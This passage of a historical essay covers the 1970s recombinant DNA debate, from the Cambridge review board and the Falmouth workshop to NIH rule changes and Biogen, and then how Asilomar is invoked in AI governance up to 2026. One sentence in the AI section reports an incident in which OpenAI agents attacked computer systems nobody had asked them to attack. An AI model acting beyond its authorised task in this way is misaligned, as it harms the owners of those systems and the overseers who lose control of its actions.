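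The Cambridge board did at least hear the critics at length. Rae Goodell, who taught science writing at MIT, interviewed Vellucci and the councillor Barbara Ackerman in the spring of 1977. In "How to Kill a Controversy" (1986), she described how scientists who favoured the research came to dominate press coverage, which helped to end the national debate. A newspaper reader in 1978 would probably have met a narrower range of expert opinion than the board heard in the autumn of 1976.

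### Why the residents and the experts nearly agreed

The board may have ended up close to NIH's position because the experts were right. Its members had no experiments to protect, so their agreement is some reason to think the Guidelines were sound. It would be a stronger reason if they had started from scratch, but they began with NIH's rules and borrowed their extra precautions from other groups.

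The residents also disagreed with Asilomar. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* states that the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted research under less strict conditions than NIH's own. For DNA from bacteria that do not exchange genes with *E. coli*, Asilomar accepted existing strains in a low-containment laboratory, NIH wanted either a weakened strain or a P3 laboratory, and Cambridge wanted the weakened strain even in a P3 laboratory. The rule became stricter with each wider review, so the near-agreement between Cambridge and NIH is weak evidence that the conference was right.

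Singer credited the residents in her March 1977 talk. But agreement with experts is a poor test of understanding, since a board that deferred to NIH would have agreed even more closely. The changes the members made are better evidence. They refused the one combination that relied on an ordinary strain and a well-run room, and they noticed that nobody outside the universities and NIH would hear if a technician fell ill. Their awkward rule about EK2, which a biologist could have fixed quickly, counts against them.

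The experts were also partly guessing, which narrowed their advantage. Singer said in the same talk that the Guidelines necessarily rested on "judgment and consensus". The experts' knowledge was also changing. Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute for Cancer Research, told the House hearings that a British group had just found that a single stretch of viral DNA could carry instructions for two proteins. A purified fragment might therefore make an unexpected second product, and he said the Guidelines did not account for this. The Cambridge board could not have known about the finding either, since it had delivered its report in December 1976.

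Cavalieri wanted a national commission with no scientists on it. That goes further than Cambridge, whose board included a specialist in infectious diseases, and it would sacrifice knowledge for independence. A physician with no stake in gene splicing would be independent and could still understand resistant infections.

A more sceptical explanation is that the city framed its question in a way that favoured the answer it got. The Harvard Crimson's *The Inevitability of Discovery*, published just after the council created the board, described the board's job as assessing the dangers. A member who thought the research unwise because it might lead to weapons, or to the redesign of human beings, had no way to put that in a recommendation about public health in Cambridge. The members also had a finished set of national rules to work from, and it is much easier to tighten someone else's rules than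 to argue that the research should stop.

Under its mandate, the board could still have reported that P3 work was too dangerous, and the council could have adopted Vellucci's ban. Ackerman, who steered the board's proposals through the council, argued against a ban on grounds that had little to do with containment. She thought the research worthwhile, and warned that if scientists could not do it in their laboratories "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a town a few miles away. The board also went beyond the city's question about P3 laboratories. Most of the rules in the ordinance apply at every containment level, and the board urged Congress to apply uniform rules to universities and industry and to set up a national registry of workers, so that doctors could follow their health for years.

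The mandate probably explains why the board disagreed with NIH only in asking for extra precautions. Weak evidence of a serious danger seems a likelier reason than the mandate for the members' decision to let the research go ahead. Reviews elsewhere provide a rough check, because some covered a wider question.

### What other communities decided

Cambridge was unusual in handing the question of recombinant DNA's risks to a lay board and then legislating, but several other places with universities reviewed the research at about the same time. Botelho (2019), however, in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, treats the Cambridge controversy as a unique moment of democratic control over science.

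The University of Michigan took up the question before Cambridge did. A university committee drawn from many disciplines considered the ethical and social questions as well as the hazards, and in March 1976 it recommended that the work go ahead under containment. The only dissenter was Shaw Livermore, a historian. He feared that society lacked the capacity to direct such a power well and that the consequences might be disastrous, but he did not claim that the bacteria would escape. The university's Regents approved the research in May by six votes to one. Singer counted the Regents among her representative public bodies, which is fair because Michigan's voters elect them in statewide elections.

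The Michigan committee considered a wider question than the Cambridge board did and reached the same verdict, which weakens the idea that Cambridge's narrow mandate decided the outcome. The Michigan review also produced an objection that fell outside the Cambridge board's mandate. But the committee consisted of people from the university that wanted to do the research, so it was less independent than the Cambridge board.

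In San Diego, Mayor Pete Wilson referred the University of California's plans to the city's Quality of Life Board, an advisory body. It concluded in 1977 that P3 research could continue under the NIH Guidelines with some additional local safeguards. The city does not appear to have passed an ordinance like Cambridge's. In Princeton, New Jersey, the local governments appointed a citizens' committee. Unlike the Cambridge board, which had been unanimous, the committee seems to have split, with a minority opposed to the higher-containment work. Princeton passed an ordinance in 1978 that let the research proceed under rules based on NIH's. Berkeley, California, passed an ordinance in 1977 that, like Cambridge's, extended the Guidelines to private laboratories.

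None of these reviews ended in a ban, which modestly supports the view that reasonable laypeople, given the evidence available in 1976 and 1977, would allow the work with precautions. But the reviews were not independent. Later committees could read the Cambridge report, and Ackerman had expected other cities to take a decision to regulate more seriously than a ban.

A town could not judge later research proposals just by copying Cambridge's ordinance. Lipson reported in 2003 that Boston had an almost identical law but had let its standing public committee lapse. Boston University then hoped to build a federal laboratory for research on biological weapons defence, and Lipson wrote that the university had severely limited access to the details and largely dictated the terms of the debate. He worked for Cambridge and had some reason to praise its system, but Boston's own health commission and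 citizens' groups had asked the Cambridge committee to help set up community oversight. The year before, that committee had run a 16-hour biosafety course over four evenings that drew people from across New England.

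## What the outcomes show, and whether they settle who should have decided

Four months after Cambridge passed its ordinance, infectious disease specialists met to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in most of the experiments, could start an epidemic. They thought it could not, and nobody has since traced an outbreak to it. Cambridge became the centre of a rich industry that uses the technique its council had paused. Supporters of Asilomar and of Cambridge both cite these results as evidence for their side.

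### The Falmouth workshop

The NIH-sponsored meeting took place in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. About fifty people, many of whom studied gut infections, asked what K-12 would need to cause an epidemic. It would have to survive the stomach, cling to the bowel wall, resist the body's defences, do some damage and reach the next person, which takes many genes working together. Samuel Formal, of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, had deliberately put genes from the bacterium that causes dysentery into K-12, and it had stayed harmless. A stray piece of frog DNA was much less likely than those genes to make it dangerous.

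Sherwood Gorbach, the Tufts University physician who chaired the workshop, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA in a laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Opponents of the bills in Congress made good use of his letter. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did not publish the papers behind it until May 1978, under the title *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, so for ten months most people had to rely on his summary.

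The summary was accurate about K-12 but included less about the older worry that K-12 might pass its plasmid to bacteria that do live in the gut. Sheldon Krimsky records in *Genetic Alchemy* that Bruce Levin, a population biologist who had been at Falmouth, wrote to NIH that the participants had not reached agreement on this point. Their unanimity about K-12 itself made the research look safer than the evidence then showed.

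Some of the reassuring evidence was already available at Asilomar. Ephraim Anderson and a British colleague, William Smith, presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. Richard Novick's working group had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb them. He also wrote that, given another chance to draft the rules, the molecular biologists would surely have brought in experts on infections. This criticism is fair because it does not depend on later findings.

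### A crippled strain and a mouse virus

Roy Curtiss, the Alabama microbiologist who had stopped his own plasmid experiments in 1974, built the best-known of the weakened strains. He called it chi-1776, in honour of the American bicentennial. It cannot make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, so it bursts if it grows without a supply of the chemical. Bile salts also kill it. Researchers complained that it was hard to keep alive even in the laboratory. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and asked NIH to relax the containment rules for them.

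The strain was somewhat hardier than its designer had predicted. Stuart Levy, a microbiologist at Tufts, found that disabled strains survived in the human gut better than expected. This did not make them dangerous, but it showed why tests in people were worth doing.

In 1971, Robert Pollack was alarmed by the possibility that someone who swallowed a bacterium carrying the complete DNA of a tumour virus could catch the virus. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, designed an experiment to test this. They chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and is not known to infect people. They still had to work in a P4 laboratory, at Fort Detrick, and opponents tried to block the experiment in court.

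The team put polyoma DNA into plasmids, which they grew in chi-1776, and into the bacterial virus lambda. They gave these to mice by mouth or injection and later tested the animals' blood for polyoma antibodies. Mice that received living chi-1776 carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. Chan and colleagues (1979) reported the lambda experiments. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports tests of the viral DNA on its own for comparison.

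| What the mice received | When injected | When fed |
|---|---|---|
| Polyoma DNA alone | 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the virus | No infection |
| Lambda preparations with one copy of polyoma DNA | No infection | No infection |
| Lambda preparations with two joined copies | At least 10 million times less infectious than the virus | No infection |

The number of copies matters because researchers have to cut the virus's circular DNA open to insert it. A mouse cell can sometimes recover a complete circle from two copies in a row, but it cannot easily do so from one.

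Most biologists concluded that cloning a tumour virus in bacteria was much safer than handling the virus itself, which laboratories did all the time. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* in December 1979. They argued that polyoma does not normally travel inside bacteria or their viruses, so even a very inefficient infection meant that the technique had opened a new route. Both conclusions fit the results, but they compare the risk with different things. A technician who would otherwise be handling polyoma is better off. A neighbour would otherwise face no polyoma, but she would most likely be exposed by mouth, and no mouse caught the virus that way.

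The experiment tested only one virus, and it could not show whether a toxin or resistance gene was safe, since those genes can do harm while they stay inside the bacterium. Cloned viral DNA also remained active if researchers put it into the right cells. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* describes plasmids grown in chi-1776 that made rat cells behave like tumour cells, and traces the effect to one of two viral fragments. Janet Mertz had hoped in 1971 to study SV40 in much the same way.

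### How NIH relaxed the rules

The revised Guidelines of January 1979 provided for their own revision and eventual elimination. NIH then changed them about every three months. In 1980 it lowered the containment required for most E. coli K-12 work to P1, the level of an ordinary laboratory.

Some members of the RAC thought this was too fast. In December 1979 one of them, a Harvard Medical School microbiologist, urged Fredrickson to reconsider. He pointed out that Levy's unfinished tests had not looked for transfer to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most gut bacteria, and that scientists at one university had organised a letter-writing campaign for the exemption. He was right that gaps remained, but waiting to close every gap would have meant never changing the rules, and the case for strict containment of ordinary K-12 experiments was much weaker by then than it had been in 1976.

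LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown University ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy. He reports that in 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to abolish the committee and make the rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept both the committee and the rules but continued to relax the rules. By about 1982, Walters writes, local institutions had taken over the little oversight that was left.

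### What a clean record can prove

By the autumn of 1977, researchers had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA projects without any sign of harm, but that record could not rule out a fairly high risk. If each project had a 1 per cent chance of causing noticeable harm, there would have been about an 8 per cent chance that 250 in a row caused none. As a rule of thumb, after *n* harmless trials one can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per trial is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 1.2 per cent for 250 projects, and it would take 300,000 harmless projects to lower it to one in 100,000.

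The technique has since become routine all over the world, so the record is now much better evidence than it was then. It could still mean either that K-12 was harmless or that containment worked. But the rules were relaxed, and after 1980 biologists did most K-12 work in ordinary laboratories with no epidemic, which favors the first explanation. The original rules were almost certainly stricter than this kind of experiment required.

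The record is less informative about experiments that the rules kept rare or forbade, such as putting toxin genes into bacteria. It also covers only harm that somebody noticed. If stomach upsets had risen slightly in Cambridge in 1978, people would probably have blamed bad food. Laboratory workers have accidentally infected themselves with engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine, so the technique has not been entirely harmless to the people who use it. The record of a gut bacterium is also weak evidence about the risks of engineering viruses that already spread between people. Scientists still dispute whether such research had anything to do with the Covid-19 pandemic.

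### The Soviet weapons programme

Cobb (2025) recalls in *Money and murder* that participants at Asilomar feared creating a disease by accident. The Soviet government was deliberately trying to create one. In April 1974, the month Paul Berg's committee met at MIT to plan the moratorium, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that used civilian biotechnology as cover for weapons research, although the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention two years before.

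Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Soviet scientists had used classical selection to breed more dangerous germs before 1972, as American weapons scientists had done before 1969. Both countries had tried to produce antibiotic-resistant strains, and recombinant DNA promised a more direct method. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the enlarged programme as driven by the new biotechnologies. Its scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, which was close to the work the Berg letter had asked everyone to put off. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that they also spent years trying to make a virus that combined genetic material from two or more others.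 The work was continuing in November 1989, when scientists and military officers met secretly at Obolensk, near Moscow, according to an excerpt from *Biological War* by the journalist Annie Jacobsen (2026).

The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to start the weapons programme. Two of the five Soviet scientists at Asilomar, Mikhail Kolosov and Yuriy Berlin, came from the institute that Ovchinnikov directed. Whether or not the two knew about the programme, people at a conference can learn little about a government from the scientists it sends.

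The programme also weakens any argument from the absence of known harm. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. As far as anyone knows, the strain was not made by gene splicing. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise until 1992, when a team led by Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who had supported the research in Cambridge, could investigate there. If a secret laboratory had released an engineered organism with milder effects, the world might never have found out.

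Neither Asilomar nor the Cambridge council could have stopped any of this. The scientists kept weapons off their agenda, and a city has no power over foreign armies. Still, if we judge the people who made decisions about the technique by its results, we should include these results as well as insulin.

### What the Cambridge pause cost

The Cambridge pause delayed P3 work at MIT by about seven months and hardly affected Harvard's, but nobody seems to have counted the experiments that either university put off.

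The pause was harder on some scientists. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard who was trying to clone an insulin gene, moved to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory for about a year and has recalled that her experiments there failed. Within months of her return, she and her colleagues got bacteria to make rat proinsulin, the molecule from which the body makes insulin. Tom Maniatis, a molecular biologist on the Harvard faculty, also left for Cold Spring Harbor, then took a post in California and returned to Harvard a few years later. Harvard had no P3 laboratory in 1976, so both might have had to do part of their work elsewhere anyway, but an unpredictable city council gave them another reason to leave.

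The national rules probably slowed research more than Cambridge's did. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set the field back by two or three years at most. The P4 requirement sent Walter Gilbert's group to England. It did not apply to the group's American rival, Genentech, which built the insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells and announced success first. Scientists had written most of that requirement. It is therefore hard to argue that involving the public in Cambridge slowed research more than leaving the details to experts did.

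### Biogen and the ordinance of 1981

Biogen, a Swiss-based company that Gilbert and Phillip Sharp of MIT had helped to found, announced in the autumn of 1980 that it would build a plant in East Cambridge. The city had no recombinant DNA law in force at the time. McKibben explains in a student newspaper report, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, that an ordinance creating a health commissioner had cancelled the 1977 rules by mistake about two years earlier, and that city officials had not noticed. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), the city had instead left the rules out of its published bylaws, and Biogen reminded it to put them back. Alfred Vellucci suspected that someone connected with the universities had tampered with the books, but there is no good evidence for this.

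The council re-enacted the old ordinance and revived the citizens' review board to consider manufacturing. Vellucci wanted to bar private firms from P3 work. "If the city does not want us, we will go elsewhere," said Andre Muller, who was setting up Biogen's American operations. James Sullivan, the city manager, replied that the board's purpose was not to obstruct companies.

In 1981 the council voted eight to one to extend its rules to large-scale research and manufacturing. The Harvard Crimson reported that companies would have to follow the NIH Guidelines, accept annual inspections, check their employees' health, warn the city before riskier work and share the cost of a professional enforcement staff. Councillor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Vellucci cast the only vote against and got an amendment requiring laboratories to be totally free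 of rodents and insects. Daniel Hayes, the review board's chairman, told him that this was impossible in buildings that housed experimental animals.

Biogen came anyway, and many companies followed.

### Whether the rules helped to build the industry

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country unexpectedly made Cambridge friendly to business and anchored the industry there. Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT, explains that investors would pay for a promising discovery, but companies also needed loans for buildings, and a banker cares about "factory permits and access to sewers 10 years from now". Because the local law covered manufacturing, the bank knew what the city would allow. Developers and the state's biotechnology trade association were soon asking other Massachusetts towns for such laws.

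The universities are the obvious rival explanation. Biogen's founders taught at Harvard and MIT, and a small company gains a great deal from being within walking distance of the people who invented its methods. Scheffler accepts this. But the universities had not kept the computer industry from leaving Cambridge for the suburbs along Route 128. Biotechnology may have needed to be near professors more than computing did, or something else in Cambridge may have changed.

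In *David Clem*, Scheffler (2023) gives several other possible explanations. Clem, who had questioned the scientists at the 1976 hearings, returned in the early 1980s as a property developer. He and his partners bought run-down factories beside MIT, converted them with the help of tax credits worth up to 25 per cent, and offered young companies cheap leases. Major banks were reluctant to lend to them, and they had to mortgage their own homes for the first project, a former hose factory. This suggests that the ordinance had done little, if anything, to reassure lenders by then.

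Comparison with other places also weakens the case that the law helped the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Genentech and many other companies grew up around San Francisco, where some firms looked for sites with fewer rules, so a strict local law was not necessary for success. Princeton and Berkeley passed ordinances too, and neither developed an industry like Cambridge's. Cambridge's success probably came mostly from its universities and supply of investors. The law may have helped a little, especially in a city where residents had already shown that they could stop a laboratory. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that the rules did not drive the industry away, as many scientists in 1977 had feared they would.

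The city's committee still exists, now as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. Under the City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Biosafety Regulation* (2009), it can inspect laboratories, review their safety manuals and approve one-year permits for work with dangerous organisms. Work that needs the highest level of containment remains illegal in the city. The fine is $300 a day for each violation, less than half the value of the 1977 fine of $200 after inflation, but the health commissioner can close a laboratory at once. Lipson (2023), in *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector*, says that recent disputes over laboratory buildings in Cambridge have been only about nuisances and housing, while residents of towns new to the industry still fear the germs. He has chaired the committee since 1998 and is hardly neutral, but the change in what people complain about is striking.

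### Whether results give anyone the right to decide

The outcomes do not settle who had the right to decide on the risks of recombinant DNA. Similarly, a surgeon's right to operate depends on the patient's consent, not on whether the patient recovers. The conclusions specialists reached at Falmouth in 1977 could not have given the scientists at Asilomar a right they lacked in 1975. If a technician had died in 1978, the Cambridge council would still have been the body the city's voters had elected.

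Fredrickson wrote that a judgment of Asilomar should make "no mention" of the fact that the hazards never appeared, and that the technique's great benefits should be inadmissible too. He was asking whether the conference had acted wisely, but the rule is at least as good for the question of who was entitled to act. Few people follow it. Cobb opens a report in the Los Angeles Review of Books by telling insulin users to be grateful for Asilomar. Gratitude would make sense if the drug would have been lost or much delayed without the conference, and nobody has shown that.

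Results are also a poor way to choose between Asilomar and Cambridge, because the two reached nearly the same decision. Both let the research proceed under containment, so they share responsibility for whatever followed. Judged by results alone, the decision should have belonged to James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, who had argued against rigid rules and turned out to be nearest the truth about K-12, but hardly anyone thinks the two of them should have decided for everybody.

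Some philosophers and political scientists think that results count towards legitimacy. Richard Arneson argues that democratic procedures are tools, and that power should go to the people whose rule would lead to the best outcomes over time. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would do better by following its directions than by relying on her own judgement. On this view, a researcher who knows nothing about air filters ought to obey a competent safety agency. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy that comes from citizens' participation and legitimacy that comes from solving their problems.

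These views are more plausible than a simple appeal to how things turned out, because a decision-maker can be lucky once without being reliable. Asilomar was a single meeting, so it has no track record. The RAC and the Cambridge committee have long ones, but if ordinary K-12 work was harmless, almost any committee overseeing it would have had a clean record. Cambridge had no valid ordinance for about two years, and nothing went wrong. A better test is how a body deals with its mistakes. NIH was slow to correct rules that were too strict, and Cambridge failed to notice that its law had lapsed.

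The philosopher David Estlund takes a middle position. He thinks a procedure must tend to produce better decisions than chance, but that being right is not enough to put someone in charge. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The scientists at Asilomar could answer that they knew the most about the molecules, but a Cambridge resident could accept that and still ask why she had to live with their decision.

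People may also disagree about whether the result was good. The industry brought Cambridge jobs, tax revenue and new medicines, but also traffic and large buildings on land that some residents of East Cambridge had wanted for a park. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Scheffler notes, the neighbourhoods nearest the companies that developed new treatments and vaccines had some of the city's worst inequality and highest death rates. Clem had asked in 1976 whether such research belonged in a crowded city. The review board could assess only the danger from the germs, because nobody had asked it how a successful industry would affect the neighbourhood.

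## How Asilomar is invoked for AI developers governing themselves

Rice Magazine quotes a question that people now ask about most powerful new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI): "Is this another Asilomar moment?" In AI, the question is usually about the researchers and companies that build the systems. Some people cite the biologists as proof that developers can stop dangerous work voluntarily, and some add that little would be lost by stopping. Others conclude that developers are also entitled to decide when the work resumes and under what rules, but this does not follow from the biologists' pause in 1974.

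### The AI researchers who met in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the organisers chose to recall the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, says in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that they modelled their meeting on the earlier one.

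AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them computer scientists. AAAI asked them to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety about AI and to consider whether research needed guidelines. The panel's interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes them as leading AI researchers. The participants doubted that machines would improve themselves in a runaway process or that people would lose control of them, and they suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

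Apart from the place, the 2009 meeting had little in common with the one in 1975. The biologists had raised the alarm about their own experiments, whereas in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and, Selman recalls, the insiders found them too alarmist. AI researchers had not paused any work, so the meeting did not have to settle how to resume it. Selman also reports that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Insiders' first judgement was a poor guide in both cases, since biologists lowered their estimates of the danger from K-12 after their conference and AI researchers raised their estimates of the danger from AI after theirs.

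### Grace's comparison

In her 2015 case study, Grace asked whether preparing for the dangers of AI was unrealistically ambitious, a narrower question than who should decide. She looked for an earlier effort with the same six handicaps, which she settled on after talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, and the prediction is complicated. The remedy is useful only if the danger is real, nobody gets much feedback on whether it is working, and the work has to start at least fifteen years ahead.

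Recombinant DNA resembled AI risk in some ways. Grace judged the arguments about it roughly as speculative as those about AI, and most of the precautions, apart from better laboratory safety, would have been wasted if the danger was imaginary. This supports the modest claim that eminent people have acted on a complicated guess before. But she thought the biological danger was less novel, since doctors would fight a new germ much as they fight an old one, with gloves, quarantine and hospitals. She also noted that leading molecular biologists had led the effort in the 1970s, while AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk.

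The last difference has shrunk a great deal since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, backed a public warning about extinction from AI in 2023, and by 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

### The principles of 2017 and the letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference called Beneficial AI at Asilomar in January 2017. The institute's founders include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan 2024), the most detailed critique of the conference, gives the attendance as over 1,000, which is almost certainly a slip. Other accounts put it at a little over 100, which fits a workshop where the attendees discussed and voted on a text.

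The conference produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. Under these principles, for example, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should put strict controls on systems that can improve themselves. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of the attendees supported. The document is known as the Asilomar AI Principles after the venue, and none of the 23 mentions recombinant DNA.

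Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. One calls for "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers without explaining what would make it healthy, and another covers the data that people generate but not the data that others collect about them. The biologists' 1975 statement was far more specific, and a researcher working with frog DNA could look up what kind of laboratory and bacterium to use. An engineer could not learn from the 2017 principles whether to start training a particular system.

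In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cites the Asilomar AI Principles but does not mention the biologists' moratorium. *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), by a journalist who had covered the 1975 conference, calls the Berg letter the first of its kind in the history of science and the new one the second. The journalist also wrote that in both cases a fairly specific worry soon came to represent a range of political, social and spiritual ones.

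More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, but the companies kept training their models. Blue and Hogan point out that events happened in the reverse order from the 1970s. The Berg letter asked for a pause so that scientists could prepare for a conference they had already proposed, whereas the AI conference came six years before the request for a pause. Nobody in 2023 had arranged a meeting where the companies would settle the rules. The signatories also had less control over the work than Berg's committee, whose members ran some of the laboratories concerned and had stopped their own experiments.

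Elon Musk was an awkward exception, since he signed the letter in the month he incorporated his AI company, xAI. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had been in a similar position because of their patent when they signed the Berg letter.

### The appeals of 2026

Nuclear and biological weapons experts met at Asilomar in April 2026. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) reports that more than 100 people attended, including representatives of leading AI laboratories. The programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a panel assigned to consider the potential for "industry-led self-regulatory approaches". The organisers' announcement describes the venue as long associated with landmark conferences on new technologies but does not name the 1975 conference.

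In June they issued seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The paper presents them as the first statement of an "Asilomar Process", again without naming the 1975 conference. The five organisers adopted the text themselves after the discussions, whereas the biologists had at least voted on theirs. Under the fourth principle, developers should assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a system and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.

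The organisers did not think developers could manage this alone. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, observe that companies usually notice a new danger long before governments can respond, but have often stopped short of restricting their commercially valuable models. They want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide which capabilities need limits. Their reasoning resembles Ephraim Anderson's complaint in 1975 that the people who made the plasmids knew too little about epidemics. A software engineer may be the first to see that a system can answer questions about pathogens, but someone who has studied weapons programmes has a better idea of which answers would matter. The meeting also discussed weapons, which Berg and his colleagues had kept off their agenda.

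That summer, company heads took up the appeals earlier made at conferences. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion among AI commentators, the writer Jasmine Sun dates the escalation to an open letter on pacing at the end of July and to the Hugging Face incident, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported him.

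The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quotes the three steps Amodei proposed. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and report on their safety practices. The leading companies would be allowed to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some means of checking compliance. The quoted steps don't mention Asilomar, but journalists saw the resemblance and made the comparison.

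*Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026), a column published in the Spanish newspaper El Español on 9 October, mostly contrasted the 1975 conference with the present. In the column's account, the warning in the 1970s came from the National Academy of Sciences and scientists who understood the technique, while today's comes from extremely rich businessmen and concerns techniques that only their companies know and control. The columnist fears that business and geopolitics will decide what happens.

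American public radio coverage was more hopeful. A 22 October report by Fountain (2026) was headlined *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety. Could AI leaders follow their guide?* The summary of a companion broadcast, *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, describes a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does, and credits the Asilomar scientists with working out how to pause their race.

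Citing Asilomar as a precedent for a pause gets the history slightly wrong. The Berg letter is the precedent for stopping research, and Asilomar, which ended the pause, is the precedent for scientists writing the conditions for starting again. A company head who invokes Asilomar in support of a slowdown may therefore be claiming the authority to set those conditions as well as to pause.

### Whether AI developers can pause

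Biologists recently did something similar with mirror life, meaning organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those found in nature. There might be nothing to stop a mirror bacterium from spreading, even one harmless in itself, because immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria all work by fitting molecules of the ordinary shape. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a paper in *Science* urging their colleagues never to make mirror bacteria. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant to work towards mirror cells.

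*AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a May 2026 column in Mint, names five conditions that made scientists' self-restraint hold and argues that AI meets none of them. It also describes the mirror-life scientists as following Asilomar's example. Comparing recombinant DNA with mirror life and AI gives a more mixed picture.

| Condition | Mirror life, 2024 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading AI systems, 2026 |
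|---|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that nobody could contain the harm | Yes | No; most hoped to contain it | No; most companies expect to control their systems |
| No commercial money has gone into the dangerous capability | Yes | Nearly true; Stanford applied for a patent that November | No |
| The community is small enough to coordinate | Yes | Yes | Few companies lead, but others follow closely |
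| No state has staked its position on getting there first | Yes | Not openly; the Soviet programme was secret | No; the United States and China both have |
| The pioneers will give up their own work | Yes | They would postpone it | Some company heads want to slow down together |

The columnist thought that all five conditions had to hold at once. The 1974 moratorium held without the first, so that cannot be true of every pause, though it may be true of a permanent one. Berg's committee asked for a delay of some months while scientists looked for precautions, and people will tolerate a lot for that long. The mirror-life scientists asked their colleagues to give up the goal altogether, but their task was easier in another respect, because nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium and no customer depended on one.

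The columnist's point about the size of the field is weaker than it looks. Thousands of people work on AI, but only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful systems, so pausing that training needs the consent of far fewer people than the Berg letter did. Two or three company heads can quickly commit more of the field than Berg could in a month of phone calls. But companies just behind the leaders could catch up during a pause, and two Chinese ones, Zhipu and Moonshot, were still building, according to the ChinaTalk discussion.

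Rival states are a more serious obstacle. The moratorium did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme, but it could still succeed as a pause among academics because few people in 1974 thought a delay in cloning viral DNA would decide the contest between the superpowers. Many people now think a delay in developing AI could decide a similar contest. The Irish Times reports that President Trump answered the call for a slowdown by stressing competition with China.

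AI developers also have no main funder like the NIH, whose grants American biologists had to consider. Investors and customers pay for AI, and they are more likely to punish a company for stopping its work than for continuing.

Most private companies doing recombinant DNA work in the 1970s reportedly followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily. This is weak evidence that companies would hold back their main product, because there were few such companies, NIH was already relaxing the rules, and the work that the rules hindered most was not yet earning anyone money.

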